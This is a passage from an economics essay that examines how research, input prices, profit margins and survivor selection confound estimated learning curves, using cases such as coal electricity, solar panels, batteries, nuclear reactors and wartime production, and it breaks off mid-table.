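The chemical study covers many products but only one company, with its own laboratories and way of choosing projects. Its result helps explain why some products had steeper curves than others, but it doesn't establish how much practice lowered the costs of the remaining products. Sinclair and colleagues cautiously conclude that the usual relation may reflect incentives to cut costs as much as learning from production.

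Evidence from other companies is mixed. In Lieberman's 37 chemical products, the slope of the curve varied with research spending, as this explanation predicts. But in Söderholm and Sundqvist's regressions for renewable energy, the effect of experience stayed fairly stable when they included research. The steel shop nearly doubled its output without a research department. Process research is probably a larger confound in chemicals than in work that is mainly assembly by hand, because a new recipe or reaction step can change the cost of every later batch. Research could still matter in assembly work, and Thompson's estimates for the wartime shipyards don't account for it.

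Lowell is a narrower case because its mills could change the number of looms per weaver almost at will and were replacing most of their workforce at the time. Few factories can do either so easily. But the problem of measuring effort arises wherever a learning curve uses labour hours, because a bonus scheme or a change in who sets the pace can affect those hours in any industry.

### When research draws on production

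Some research uses what a plant has learned from production. Engineers may study a year of failed batches before redesigning a process, and at one car plant, managers worked through problems that assembly teams had written on whiteboards. It seems reasonable to count the resulting savings as learning if the engineers could not have found them without that production. But the savings also required someone to examine the batches and change the process.

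In such a case, the effects of experience and research interact. More production gives engineers more to study, and a larger team of engineers can learn more from the same production. As with plant size, holding research constant can hide part of the effect of experience, while leaving it out attributes to experience the gains from projects that the engineers would have carried out anyway. Knowing why the company started each project helps to separate the two effects, and Sinclair and colleagues could get this information from its staff.

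Ishikawa also quotes Arrow's remark that "there is no gain in acquiring the same information twice." Cumulative output gives every batch the same weight, but an engineer can learn more from a batch that fails in a new way than from the thousandth normal one, which mostly confirms what the plant's staff already know.

Research does not necessarily happen where most production does. Ishikawa cites George Gibb's history of New England machine building, which found that American textile machinery improved enormously between 1825 and 1845, but that few of the inventions came from Lowell, then the country's largest textile centre.

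Separating these influences requires records of what each product cost to make, how much research it received, and why it received that research. Companies rarely share these records, and many published learning curves use the prices customers paid instead.

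## What happens when the curve is drawn from prices?

When the curve is drawn from prices, its slope also reflects changes in what manufacturers pay for materials and in how much profit they make. Either can lower a product's price for years while manufacturers keep using the same labour and materials for each unit.

Even a firm willing to share its costs might not know them exactly. Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew point out in *The cost-quantity relations and the diverse patterns of "learning by doing"* (2017) that a company with several products probably can't say precisely what each one costs. A firm also changes its apparent costs when it records a purchase as an investment instead of an expense.

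The Boston Consulting Group built its experience curve on prices in 1966. According to Henderson, in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, the main evidence came from semiconductors. The consultants compared prices from the Electronic Industries Association with the industry's cumulative output. Some prices fell by about 25% after inflation with each doubling of cumulative output, and this pattern became the experience curve. Others stayed level in current dollars for long periods and then began to fall steeply.

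A changing profit margin could produce the second pattern. Suppose a component costs $80 to make and sells for $100, and its cost falls by 20% with each doubling of output. The maker holds the price at $100 for three doublings, by which time the cost is $41. Competitors then arrive, and after two more doublings the cost is $26 and the price is $33. A curve fitted to the first three doublings gives a learning rate of zero, and one fitted to the last two gives 43%. Only the whole series gives the true 20%, because the percentage margin has returned to where it started.

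### What a price contains

A price can be split into three parts:

price = (1 + m) × (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …)

Each p is the price of an input, such as steel or an hour of labour, and each q is the quantity of that input used to make one unit of the product. The markup, m, is profit as a share of cost. When workers learn, they mainly reduce the quantities, by wasting less material or taking less time.

In the table below, a product starts with $40 of material, $40 of labour and other inputs, and a markup of 25%. Each later row shows the effect of one change while cumulative output doubles twice.

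| Change | Material | Labour and other | Markup | Price | Apparent learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | $40 | 25% | $100 | 0% |
| Makers use a quarter less of every input | $30 | $30 | 25% | $75 | 13% |
| The material's price halves | $20 | $40 | 25% | $75 | 13% |
| Competition removes the markup | $40 | $40 | 0% | $80 | 11% |
| The material's price halves and the markup disappears | $20 | $40 | 0% | $60 | 23% |

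Real learning and a cheaper material give the same price and the same learning rate. The last row looks like a typical experience curve, although the makers still use as much of every input per unit as they did at the start.

Margins cannot keep shrinking for long, because firms eventually stop selling at a loss. A forecaster who extends the curve will therefore expect price cuts that don't come. Forecasts based on falling prices for AI services carry the same risk.

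Prices sometimes follow costs closely. Dosi and colleagues studied 1,620 Indian firms that each made a single product, so each firm's accounts showed what its product cost. Changes in unit cost explained 92% of the variation in price within firms over time, and a 1% rise in cost went with a price rise of about 0.95%. This suggests that large price movements reflect costs, but a margin that shrinks by one or two percentage points a year would hardly lower the 92% figure and could still noticeably distort a learning curve over 15 years.

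### Coal-fired electricity

Electricity from coal is a useful case because engineers know exactly how its costs fit together. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, reconstructed the average cost in the United States from 1882 to 2006 as the sum of three parts:

- Fuel cost is the price of coal delivered to the plant, divided by the energy in the coal and by the plant's efficiency in turning that energy into electricity.
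- Capital cost is the yearly payment on the money borrowed to build the plant, divided by the electricity it generates in a year.
- Operating and maintenance cost covers the rest, and was usually 5–15% of the total.

The cost of a kilowatt-hour fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970. McNerney and colleagues attribute 55% of the fall to better efficiency and 12% to cheaper construction. Another 26% came from running plants more of the time. Early power stations mostly supplied lighting, which customers needed for only a few hours a day, and later uses of electricity spread demand more evenly. A plant that generates twice as much in a year halves its capital cost per kilowatt-hour, even if nobody has learned to build or run it better.

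The price of coal at the mine contributed almost nothing to the fall. It rose slightly over the period, which on its own would have made electricity a little more expensive. McNerney and colleagues found that it behaved much like a random walk, in which each year's price is the previous year's plus an unpredictable change. They attribute this to coal being a traded commodity. If traders expected coal to become much more expensive, they would buy and store it now, which would raise the price immediately. Large predictable trends should therefore not last.

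The statistical evidence that coal prices follow a random walk is modest. In a random walk, the coefficient linking one year's log price to the previous year's is exactly 1, and the estimate was 0.956 ± 0.053. At 0.956, a price above its long-run average would lose half of the excess in about 15 years, which is hard to distinguish from a random walk with a century of data. But neither model has a downward trend, so more than a century of mining coal and burning it in power plants did not make the coal itself steadily cheaper.

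Fuel prices mattered much more over shorter periods. Between 1968 and 1978 the cost of generating electricity rose by 131%, and the rise in coal prices alone would have raised it by 64%. Coal prices rose mainly because of the oil embargo, an expected miners' strike and higher wages. A learning curve fitted to that decade would slope upwards even if the plants' engineers were learning how to cut costs.

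A commodity input also limits how far a learning curve can fall. Suppose fuel is $20 of a $100 total and never gets cheaper, while the other $80 falls by 20% with each doubling. The first doubling lowers the total by 16%, the sixth by 11% and the eleventh by 6%. McNerney and colleagues call the limit a fluctuating floor, because it moves with the price of coal. The average efficiency of American plants rose from under 3% in the earliest plants to about 33% by the 1960s and has stayed there since. Raising it to 43% would cut fuel cost by less than a quarter.

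Construction costs looked more like those of an improving technology until 1970, falling by a factor of about five. McNerney and colleagues roughly estimate that larger generating units account for about a third of that fall in proportional terms. Construction costs then doubled between 1970 and 1987, partly because new laws required pollution controls. Sulphur scrubbers make a plant better, but a curve in dollars per kilowatt shows only the added cost.

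### Solar panels

Solar panels are the best-known example of a learning curve based on prices. Our World in Data gives their learning rate as 20.2%. Nemet (2006), in *How well does Learning-by-doing Explain Cost Reductions…?*, found that the rate depends heavily on whose prices a researcher uses. One worldwide survey gave 26% and another gave 17%, and the surveys differed most in the early years.

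Customers also changed the most in those early years. In 1974, satellites accounted for 96% of the market. By 1979, 64% of the market was for uses on the ground, such as telephone relays and navigation buoys. Satellite panels cost 2.5 times as much per watt. If these market shares refer to watts sold, the average price would have fallen by 37% even if neither kind had become cheaper.

The price of solar panels fell by two thirds between 1975 and 1979, and Nemet could attribute less than half of the fall to changes in the panels and factories. He calculated that the move from satellites to the ground accounted for $22 of the remaining $28 per watt. Ground panels were simpler to make, and makers aimed for a life of about five years instead of twenty. Satellite builders could also afford to pay more, so some of the difference was probably profit.

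Competition increased at the same time. Only two American firms sold panels for use on the ground in the early 1970s, compared with about 20 in 1978 and dozens by 1983. Nemet considers it plausible that profit margins fell from 30–50% to almost nothing by 2001. Falling margins would then account for three to five percentage points of the 23% learning rate he measured from prices, and falling costs would account for the rest.

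To find out what lowered the cost itself, Nemet calculated how much each technical change would have saved. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, repeated the exercise with cost data and a more detailed model. They divided the fall in dollars per watt as follows:

| Cause | Nemet, 1980–2001 | Kavlak and colleagues, 1980–2001 | Kavlak and colleagues, 2001–2012 |
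|---|---|---|---|
| Larger plants | 43% | 8% | 36% |
| More efficient panels | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| Lower silicon price | 12% | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon used | 3% | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | Left out | 22% | 14% |
| Fewer rejects | 2% | 7% | 7% |
| Other or unexplained | 7% | −5% | 4% |

Over the period both studies cover, they disagree most about plant size. Nemet assumed that a larger plant lowers every cost, while Kavlak and colleagues applied the saving only to costs other than materials. Nemet also put the growth in the average plant's yearly output much higher, at 112-fold in watts. Kavlak and colleagues put it at 13-fold in watts and less than fivefold in panels, and used the panel figure to avoid counting efficiency gains twice. Under these assumptions, growth in plant size cuts all costs by 57% in Nemet's model, but in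 the later model it cuts only non-material costs, by 34%.

The later estimate is more convincing because it includes the other materials and avoids double-counting, but any such decomposition depends on the available data on plant sizes. The silicon price was important in both studies, but in this period it depended little on solar panel production. Panel makers bought silicon from an industry that mainly supplied computer chips, and the chip industry's improvements made silicon cheaper.

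Kavlak and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall between 1980 and 2012 came from different kinds of activity. They assigned 59% to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and 7% to learning by doing, which they define as small improvements from repeated, routine manufacturing. The 7% is the saving from fewer rejects, the only change they assigned to learning. They acknowledge that factory experience may also have helped manufacturers produce larger wafers and waste less silicon. If experience produced all of those gains, learning's share would be about 32%.

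These shares are of the fall in dollars, while a learning curve measures percentage falls. About 89% of the dollar decline came before 2001, when panels were expensive, so the totals for 1980–2012 mostly describe the earlier period. In proportional terms, about 40% of the decline came after 2001, when larger plants were the main cause. Economies of scale therefore matter more to the slope of the solar curve than the 22% figure suggests.

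Buying more panels may have had a large effect even though learning's share was small. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market led to about 60% of the fall, because larger sales encouraged firms to build bigger plants and pay for research. That figure assumes that private research produced half of the gains from research. If it produced none, the policies would still account for about a third of the fall.

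A follow-up, *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025), traced particular inventions instead of estimating new percentages. According to the trade publication pv magazine, it identified 81 innovations since 1970, most from outside the solar industry. A count weights minor and major inventions equally, so it can't show how much of the fall in costs came from outside the industry. The 2018 study put an upper limit of 23% on that share for panels.

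### Batteries

Lithium-ion batteries have a learning rate of 18.9% when measured by price, according to Our World in Data. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) applied the same method to the cost of cylindrical cells between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. Packing more charge into each cell accounted for 38% of the fall in cost, and lower prices for the materials of the cathode, the battery's positive electrode, accounted for another 18%. The price of the main cathode material fell from about $87 a kilogram to $40, so the halving of a material's price in the earlier table is realistic.

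pv magazine's *Behind the price drops in lithium-ion batteries* (2021) reports that the team attributed 54% of the fall to research and development, 30% to economies of scale and only 2% to learning by doing. As with solar panels, the last figure depends on a narrow definition of learning. It is still far too small to support the usual reading of the battery curve, in which practice at making batteries is what makes them cheaper.

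Lithium-ion battery pack prices recently fell 8% in a year, even though cobalt and lithium became more expensive. *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (Energy-Storage.news, 2025) attributes part of the fall to intense competition and excess factory capacity. BloombergNEF (2025), the research firm that collected the prices, says that margins dipped only slightly and that innovation and greater efficiency also contributed. In a price curve, higher metal prices would hide some of that improvement, while thinner margins would exaggerate it.

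### When prices rise with experience

Prices can also make learning look smaller than it is, or hide it completely. Dosi and colleagues estimated price curves for many Indian products, using company reports from 1988 to 2012. The curves often had the usual downward slope. With each doubling of a firm's cumulative output, the price of washing machines fell by 23% and that of passenger cars by 11%. But the price of generators rose by 35%, and that of equipment for moving materials by 52%.

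Dosi and colleagues suggest that firms were learning to make better products. Suppose the cost of each model falls by 20% with a doubling of output, but the maker then replaces it with a better one that costs 30% more. A price that starts at $100 goes to $80, then $104, $83 and $108. Anyone who can't tell the models apart will see the price drift upwards. McNerney and colleagues give a similar example from the car industry. The price of Ford's Model T fell smoothly along a learning curve until Ford stopped making it, and the better cars that followed cost more.

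The Indian data offer some indirect support. Rising prices were more common in industries where firms compete by improving their products, such as machinery and electronics. In all four industry groups that Dosi and colleagues compared, firms that spent more on research had curves that fell less steeply or rose more steeply. In three of the groups, higher investment was associated with steeper falls, as it would be if new equipment lowered production costs.

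However, Dosi and colleagues did not measure quality directly, and they present their explanation as a conjecture. A firm that does more research may also face less competition and charge a higher markup. A category such as generators includes very different machines, so the average price would rise if customers began to buy larger ones. The correction for inflation may also contribute, because Dosi and colleagues divided each price by an index of prices in the product's own industry. If every firm in an industry learns equally fast, the index falls with the prices and the learning disappears from the data. A product whose price falls more slowly than others in its industry will even appear to become more expensive.

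Better products flatten a curve in this way, whereas hidden defects, like the cracks in the Liberty ships, make it steeper.

### Which corrections work

Adjusting for general inflation is necessary but does little about input prices. McNerney and colleagues used an index for the whole economy because they wanted to measure changes in the price of coal relative to other goods. A researcher who wants to remove such changes has to divide the product's price by an index of its input prices. In the earlier table, halving the material's price lowers both that index and the product's price by 25%, so the false learning disappears. The index doesn't change when competition removes the markup, so dividing by it doesn't remove the false learning in that case.

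Correcting prices with an input index can also remove part of the effect of cumulative output. By 2012 solar manufacturers were buying about 90% of the world's purified silicon, and Kavlak and colleagues attribute its lower price after 2001 mainly to silicon producers expanding to meet their demand. Making more panels therefore helped to make silicon cheaper, and a correction for the silicon price would hide this.

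Physical measures, such as labour hours per ship or grams of silicon per panel, avoid both input prices and margins. They are the best evidence of whether producers are getting more out of an input. But each measure covers only one input, so it misses any switch to another, and adding hours to grams requires prices again. The unit of output also matters, because silicon per watt falls when panels become more efficient, even if each panel contains as much silicon as before.

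Adjusting for quality means dividing the price by a measure of what the product does, such as watts for a solar panel. This works if the measure covers most of what buyers care about. In the 1970s, watts did not cover how long a panel lasted. If a panel that costs $10 per watt and lasts 20 years is replaced by one that costs $5 per watt and lasts five, the price per watt halves, but the cost per watt for each year of use doubles from 50 cents to $1. Statisticians can adjust for several features at once by estimating how much buyers pay for each, but only for features that have been recorded.

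Profit margins are the hardest confound to correct for without cost data. Nemet describes how Irwin and Klenow estimated each semiconductor firm's costs from its price and market share by assuming that every firm chooses its output in response to its rivals' output. The estimates depend on that assumption, which is doubtful when a firm sells at a loss to win customers.

Where engineers know what makes up a product's cost, a full cost equation like the ones for coal and solar power is better than any of these corrections alone. It separates input prices, quantities and margins, and it can be checked against actual costs. Researchers must still decide whether each improvement came from production experience or from research. The equation also needs data from a representative sample of manufacturers. Kavlak and colleagues acknowledge that their sources do not cover every firm, and firms that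 went bankrupt are especially easy to miss.

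## What is missed when only surviving firms and technologies are counted?

A bankrupt firm can distort an industry's learning curve even when researchers have complete records of the firm. Firms with high costs are more likely to close, and their closure lowers the industry's average cost. Cumulative output keeps rising, so the industry appears to be learning even if no firm has cut its own costs.

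Suppose five firms make the same product at constant unit costs of $6, $8, $10, $12 and $14. The industry makes 500 units each period, split equally among the firms still open. After each period, the firm with the highest unit cost closes.

| Period | Unit costs of the open firms | Average cost | Cumulative output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6, $8, $10, $12, $14 | $10 | 500 |
| 2 | $6, $8, $10, $12 | $9 | 1,000 |
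| 3 | $6, $8, $10 | $8 | 1,500 |
| 4 | $6, $8 | $7 | 2,000 |
| 5 | $6 | $6 | 2,500 |

Average cost falls by 40% while cumulative output grows fivefold. Between the first and last points, that is about 20% per doubling of output, although no firm improved. A regression on the five points gives a learning rate of 19% and explains 91% of the variation in log cost, almost as much as the learning curve for Boeing's B-17 does.

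Average cost falls by 10% in the first doubling and by 22% in the second, whereas the decline in a true learning curve would not speed up. The decline also has to stop once only the $6 firm is left. In a real industry, however, new firms keep entering, and if some have costs below $6, the average can keep falling for decades.

### Four kinds of selection

An industry's average cost can also fall without any firm closing, because buyers move their orders to cheaper producers. If a firm with a unit cost of $6 and a firm with a unit cost of $14 each make half of an industry's output, the average cost is $10. If the cheaper firm's share grows to three quarters, the average falls to $8, even though neither firm's cost has changed. Economists call this reallocation. Governments can cause it too, as the Maritime Commission did when it gave further contracts to yards that had built Liberty ships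 quickly.

A similar effect can occur inside one firm when slower workers leave. Suppose half of a workshop's units come from workers who take 8 hours per unit and half from workers who take 12, so the average is 10 hours. If workers who take 8 hours replace the slower ones, the average falls to 8, even though no worker has become faster.

Selection also affects which technologies researchers can estimate a learning curve for. They need years of cost and output data, and a technology that stayed expensive may never have sold enough to produce that data.

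Comparing each firm only with its own past, as firm fixed effects do, removes some of these distortions:

| What changes | Does comparison within one firm remove it? |
|---|---|
| Weak firms close | Yes, unless survival depends on how fast a firm improves |
| Buyers move orders to cheaper firms | Yes, although the growing firm may also gain economies of scale |
| Workers who do badly leave | No, because the firm's own average improves |
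| Technologies that never became cheap go unstudied | No, because they have no data to compare |

In the five-firm industry, such a comparison would correctly give an exponent of zero. To account for changes in the workforce, researchers have to follow individual workers, as Leunig did with the spinners in Holyoke, or find a group that has not yet gone through the same sorting. Levitt, List and Syverson's car plant had such a group. Clancy describes how the plant began running a second line halfway through the year. After a week of training, the new line's workers had the same defect rate on their first full day as the workers on the original shift. Careless workers had had months to leave the original shift but not the new one, so turnover probably explains little of the fall in defects. The plant may have hired the second group more carefully, but it seems more likely that the improvements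 were in its procedures by then.

### When the fastest improvers survive

Firm fixed effects don't remove the distortion if firms' costs fall at different speeds and the slow improvers disappear.

Suppose every firm in an industry starts with the same unit cost. Half of them cut their cost by 20% with each doubling of their own output, and half never improve. Those that never improve close after one doubling, while the others last for at least four. A regression with firm fixed effects gives more weight to firms whose output varies more. With one observation at the start and one after each doubling, a firm that lasts for four doublings gets 20 times the weight of a firm that lasts for one, and the estimated learning rate is 19%. Averaging the exponents of all the firms that started gives only 11%, which is a better guide for a new firm that doesn't know which kind it is. If the data include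 only firms still open at the end, the estimate is 20%.

Some evidence suggests that a firm's survival depends on its performance trend. *Firm dynamics and productivity by age* (2025) followed Irish manufacturing and service firms over 13 years and found that performance had been declining at those that closed in the years before they did so. Some of that decline may have resulted from losing customers rather than caused it. Either way, a researcher who keeps only firms with complete records will leave out many whose performance was declining.

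Survivor selection can also make learning look smaller than it is. An experienced firm may have the savings or loyal customers to get through a bad year, while a new firm with the same costs has to close. The surviving new firms then have unusually low costs, while the surviving experienced firms include some with high costs, so comparing the two groups understates how much experience lowers costs.

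Economists face the same problem when they estimate how much capital contributes to output. Their standard correction, which Olley and Pakes published in 1996, estimates each firm's chance of staying open and adjusts for it when comparing the firms that remain. Utamaru examines how exit biases estimates of capital's contribution when firms observe demand before deciding whether to close. Nobody appears to have applied this kind of correction to a learning curve, so we do not know how much it would change a typical learning rate, or in which direction.

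### How much productivity growth comes from turnover?

Economists have measured how turnover affects productivity much more often than how it affects learning curves. They divide an industry's productivity growth into the gains of surviving producers and the contribution of entry, exit and shifts in market share. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan report in *Aggregate Productivity Growth* that much of the movement of output and inputs between producers takes place within sectors. An industry-wide learning curve will therefore include the effects of this movement.

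Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* that virtually all labour productivity growth in American retailing in the 1990s came from new establishments displacing much less productive ones. In American manufacturing, roughly 30% of productivity growth over ten years has come from new plants replacing less productive ones that closed.

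Steel is closer to the industries for which people draw learning curves. In *Reallocation and Technology*, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2015) used data on American steel plants from 1963 to 2002, when minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces, were displacing integrated mills, which make steel from ore. They found that this displacement accounted for a third of the increase in the industry's productivity. If turnover accounted for a third of the fall in log cost along an 80% learning curve, the exponent within firms would be 0.21 instead of 0.32, and the learning rate would be about 14% instead of 20%.

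That calculation is only illustrative, because a share of productivity growth is not a share of a learning exponent. It also treats turnover and improvement as separate, although they were linked in steel. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker found that competition from the minimills caused productivity to rebound at the surviving integrated mills. Following only those mills would remove the effect of displacement but still include the effect of competition, which has little to do with how much steel the mills had made.

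The size of the turnover effect varies between countries and periods. Alais and Scott (2025), in *Productivity slowdown and firm demographics*, found that turnover's share of French productivity gains declined between 2003 and 2022, although closing firms were still among the least productive. In Japan, firm exits have even lowered average productivity. Fukao, Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Sources of Productivity Growth by Firm Size*, connect this with mergers, which remove many productive firms from the data even though their factories may keep operating.

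The measured contribution of entry and exit also depends on the comparison researchers choose. Suppose every firm starts with a cost of $10, the survivors get down to $8, and new firms also enter at $8. The entrants lowered the industry's cost by $2 compared with the old average, but by nothing compared with the survivors at the same date. Using Slovenian manufacturing data, Melitz and Polanec, in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, found that such choices could change the measured contribution by up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth over five years. Cherniwchan and Najjar (2026), in *Sample Bias in Decompositions of Economic Dynamics*, show that the usual calculation is also biased when researchers have only a sample of firms. Turnover is clearly large in some industries, but a percentage from one study is not a reliable correction for another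 industry's learning curve.

### Why new plants are small

The five-firm example assumes that the firm with the highest costs always closes first. Real firms close when they cannot make a profit, which depends on their customers as well as their costs.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2016), in *The Slow Growth of New Plants*, separated the two for American plants making ten simple products, including concrete, cardboard boxes, white bread and ice. The census recorded physical quantities for these products, so they could measure efficiency as physical output per combined unit of labour, capital and materials. They also estimated demand, meaning how much a plant would sell if every plant in its industry charged the same price. About 9,000 observations from the censuses of 1977 to 1992 gave these averages, relative to plants at least 15 years old:

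| Plant | Efficiency | Sales at the same price |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years old | 2% higher | 41% as much |
| 5–9 years old | About the same | 62% as much |
| 10–14 years old | About the same | 68% as much |
| Closes before the next census | 2% lower | 55% as much |

New plants are small because few customers buy from them, not because they are inefficient. Closing plants also differ from old ones far more in demand than in efficiency. Their demand is lower by about 40% of a standard deviation and their efficiency by about 7%, a comparison that allows for demand varying more from plant to plant. Replacing weak plants therefore does little to lower average cost in these industries. If a fifth of output moved from closing plants to new ones between censuses, efficiency would rise by less than 1%.

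The table is also hard to reconcile with the learning curve, because old plants are no more efficient than new ones, even though they have made far more and have survived years in which less efficient plants closed. Plants may still learn, since the youngest group includes plants up to five years old and so can hide fast improvement in the first months. Newer plants may also have had better equipment, which would offset the older plants' experience. Knowledge shared by every plant in an industry would not appear in the comparison.

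Plants clearly gained customers as they aged. In the model that Foster and colleagues fitted to the data, most of this growth came from the plant's own past production, because charging less now wins buyers who return later. If a researcher measures output by its dollar value, a plant that can charge more once it has loyal customers will seem to have become more productive, even if its skill hasn't improved. Bahk and Gort measured output by the value of shipments, so their estimates of learning in new plants may include some of this price effect.

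Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, found that physically efficient plants tend to charge lower prices, so revenue-based measures understate their productivity. Earlier studies that used revenue therefore failed to separate the opposing effects of efficiency and demand on plant survival.

Counting only surviving plants can also exaggerate how quickly demand grows as a plant ages. Among firms with a single plant, new plants sell 41% less than old ones at the same price, while plants aged five to nine sell only 7% less. Foster and colleagues attribute part of this apparently rapid growth to the closure of plants with very low demand. About a third of these five-to-nine-year-old plants close before the next census.

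### Reactors that became more expensive

Nuclear reactors are the best-known technology whose cost rose as experience accumulated. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the cost of electricity from American nuclear plants has generally risen two- or threefold since the early plants. For several decades, forecasts of this cost were too low by a factor of about three.

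In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, Grubler (2010) used little-known public records and found that costs rose substantially in what was arguably the most successful expansion of nuclear power in any industrialised country. He called this "negative learning by doing". Costs rose despite central decision-making, standard designs, stable regulation and short construction times, which should have helped contain them. The programme's planners had expected long runs of similar reactors to become cheaper.

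Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, repeated the exercise with construction costs that the French Court of Auditors had since published. They found that earlier studies had overestimated the escalation. Reactors became more expensive over the whole programme, but there was evidence of a learning curve among reactors of the same size and type.

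The two findings are compatible. Suppose the first reactor of one design costs 100 and cost falls by 5% with each doubling, so the eighth costs 86. The builders then move to a larger and more complex design, whose first reactor costs 120 and eighth costs 103. They learn at the same rate on both designs, but the sixteenth reactor they build costs more than the first. The opposite happened with solar panels in the 1970s, when simpler panels made the curve steeper.

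Rising costs therefore don't show that practice makes builders worse, though experience may have contributed to the more expensive designs. Some researchers argue that experience led American reactor makers to attempt bigger and more complex plants, which took longer to build and needed closer supervision by regulators. If so, the total effect of experience includes the extra cost, just as it includes savings from larger factories that experience makes possible. A utility ordering eight copies of one reactor would want the curve for that design, while a government planning a 30-year programme would be safer with the curve that includes design changes.

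The evidence for negative learning is also selective. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, objects that the claim is extraordinary and that the analyses behind it came from the United States and France. Results from a wider range of countries and designs are more mixed. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026), a study of future fusion costs, cites historical learning rates for fission of 2% to 15%, as well as reports of negative rates.

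### Technologies that have no curve

When a product's costs rise, its buyers usually leave and production stops, leaving few data points to plot, unless a government keeps ordering it. Clancy notes that this affects even the common intuition that young technologies improve quickly and mature ones slowly, because a young technology that fails to become cheap never matures.

Early costs can also mislead in the other direction. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Uses and Abuses of Learning, Experience, and Knowledge Curves*, Edward Rubin said that the cost of equipment for removing sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from coal plant exhaust often rose significantly over the first few projects before it began to fall. Regulation had created the market, so production continued while costs were rising. Without regulation, buyers might have given up after the third or fourth project,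 and the technology would have either a rising cost curve or none.

Another participant asked about technologies that never reached production. Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had presented learning rates of 10–30% from a wide range of examples, agreed that leaving out failed technologies was one of the biggest drawbacks of estimating learning rates from past cases. His examples of rising costs were the Lockheed TriStar airliner and American and French nuclear reactors. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of hydrogen production, also cites reactors as its exception to falling costs. Rising costs may be rare, or researchers may seldom report them.

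Published collections of cost data favor successful technologies in at least one way. Farmer and Lafond assembled data on 66 technologies, mostly from a database whose creators had collected what was available in the literature. Only crude oil and nuclear electricity had rising costs over the period. Farmer and Lafond then dropped 13 technologies, including these two, because the data did not show a statistically significant improvement. They disclosed this, and it was reasonable for a study of how to forecast improving technologies, but readers can learn little from their forecast errors about technologies that might not improve.

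This step changed the typical rate of progress only slightly. The median yearly fall in cost is about 7% for the 53 retained technologies and about 6% for all 66. The test removed erratic technologies as well as stagnant ones. It excluded Brazilian ethanol, whose cost fell by about 5% a year with large swings, and kept American milk, whose cost fell steadily by 2% a year. The remaining curves therefore look more regular than the full collection.

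The technologies that never entered the database are a bigger worry, because nobody can check them this way. Sources that do not depend on published curves give some evidence that rising curves are more common than two in 66. Dosi and colleagues used company reports that covered Indian products whether or not they had become cheaper. Several of those products had rising price curves, though better quality may be the reason.

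Nobody appears to have measured how much omitting the missing technologies raises the average published learning rate. The effect depends mainly on how many are missing. If the published average is 20% and the literature omits one technology with no improvement for every four it includes, the average across all technologies is 16%. If it omits one for every one it includes, the average is 10%. Researchers would need a list compiled before the results were known, such as every energy technology that a government funded in a particular year, with costs for the abandoned ones as well.

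The missing cases matter little when forecasting the price of solar panels, which have already survived, but a great deal for a technology that has produced only its first few units, since it may become the kind of case that goes unrecorded.

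## How much learning remains in studies that deal with the confounds?

Weapons made in the Second World War are less prone to this kind of selection, because the American government kept ordering many of them whether or not they became cheaper. It also decided how many to order mainly on military grounds. Lafond and colleagues used this to estimate that roughly half of the wartime fall in costs came from experience.

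### Why wartime orders help

American defence spending grew almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and officials gave little weight to price. In 1940 the government had twelve criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 it had three: fast delivery, keeping the best factories free for the most difficult work, and using firms that needed the least new machinery. A review board that the War Department set up in 1943 noted that "the criterion is not low costs but victory."

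Reverse causality largely disappears if lower costs don't bring larger orders. Collinearity is also less severe, because military output rose quickly, levelled off and then fell. Ford, for example, started making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut back sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per car kept falling during the cutback, unlike at Boeing's Seattle plant when it cut back. Economies of scale can't explain that, but experience or the passage of time could.

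The war did not completely separate experience from time. In Lafond and colleagues' three datasets, the correlation between the two ranges from 0.59 to 0.86. The published 2022 version of their study calls these correlations weak, which understates them, but they are lower than the correlations above 0.9 in Lieberman's data on chemicals.

### Three sets of wartime data

The first set contains monthly labour hours per unit for 152 products or plants. Most are aircraft, and the rest are five kinds of ship and 23 Ford products, mainly vehicles. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 products, including guns, ammunition, trucks and warships. Greenwald found these costs in a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives. The third contains contract price indices for different branches of the War Department, such as the Air Forces and the Signal Corps.

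To calculate cumulative output, Lafond and colleagues also needed to know how much experience manufacturers had before the war. For the second and third sets, they made rough estimates by type of product. American firms built about 60,000 airplanes before the war and about 300,000 during it, so they assumed each aircraft model started with experience equal to a fifth of its wartime output. The P-61 night fighter had a wartime output of 680, so it starts with 136. This is crude, since nobody had built a P-61 before, but starting from zero would ignore what the industry already knew.

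They then ran a regression in first differences, which compares changes from month to month instead of levels:

change in log cost = −h − b × (change in log Y)

As in Nordhaus's model, h is the rate at which cost falls without learning, Y is cumulative output and b is the learning exponent. Suppose that cumulative output grows by 30% in one month and hours per unit fall by 8%, while in a slower month cumulative output grows by 5% and hours per unit fall by 3%. The extra 25 points of growth went with an extra 5-point fall in hours, so b is 5/25, or 0.2. In the slower month, learning accounts for 0.2 × 5, or 1 point, of the fall in hours, and h is the remaining 2% a month.

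The second set has only two dates for each product, so there the regression uses the total change in cost, the total change in cumulative output and the number of months between the two dates. These are the results, with the exponents again written as positive numbers:

| Data | b without a time trend | b with a time trend | Fall per doubling, with the trend | Share of the fall assigned to the trend |
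|---|---|---|---|---|
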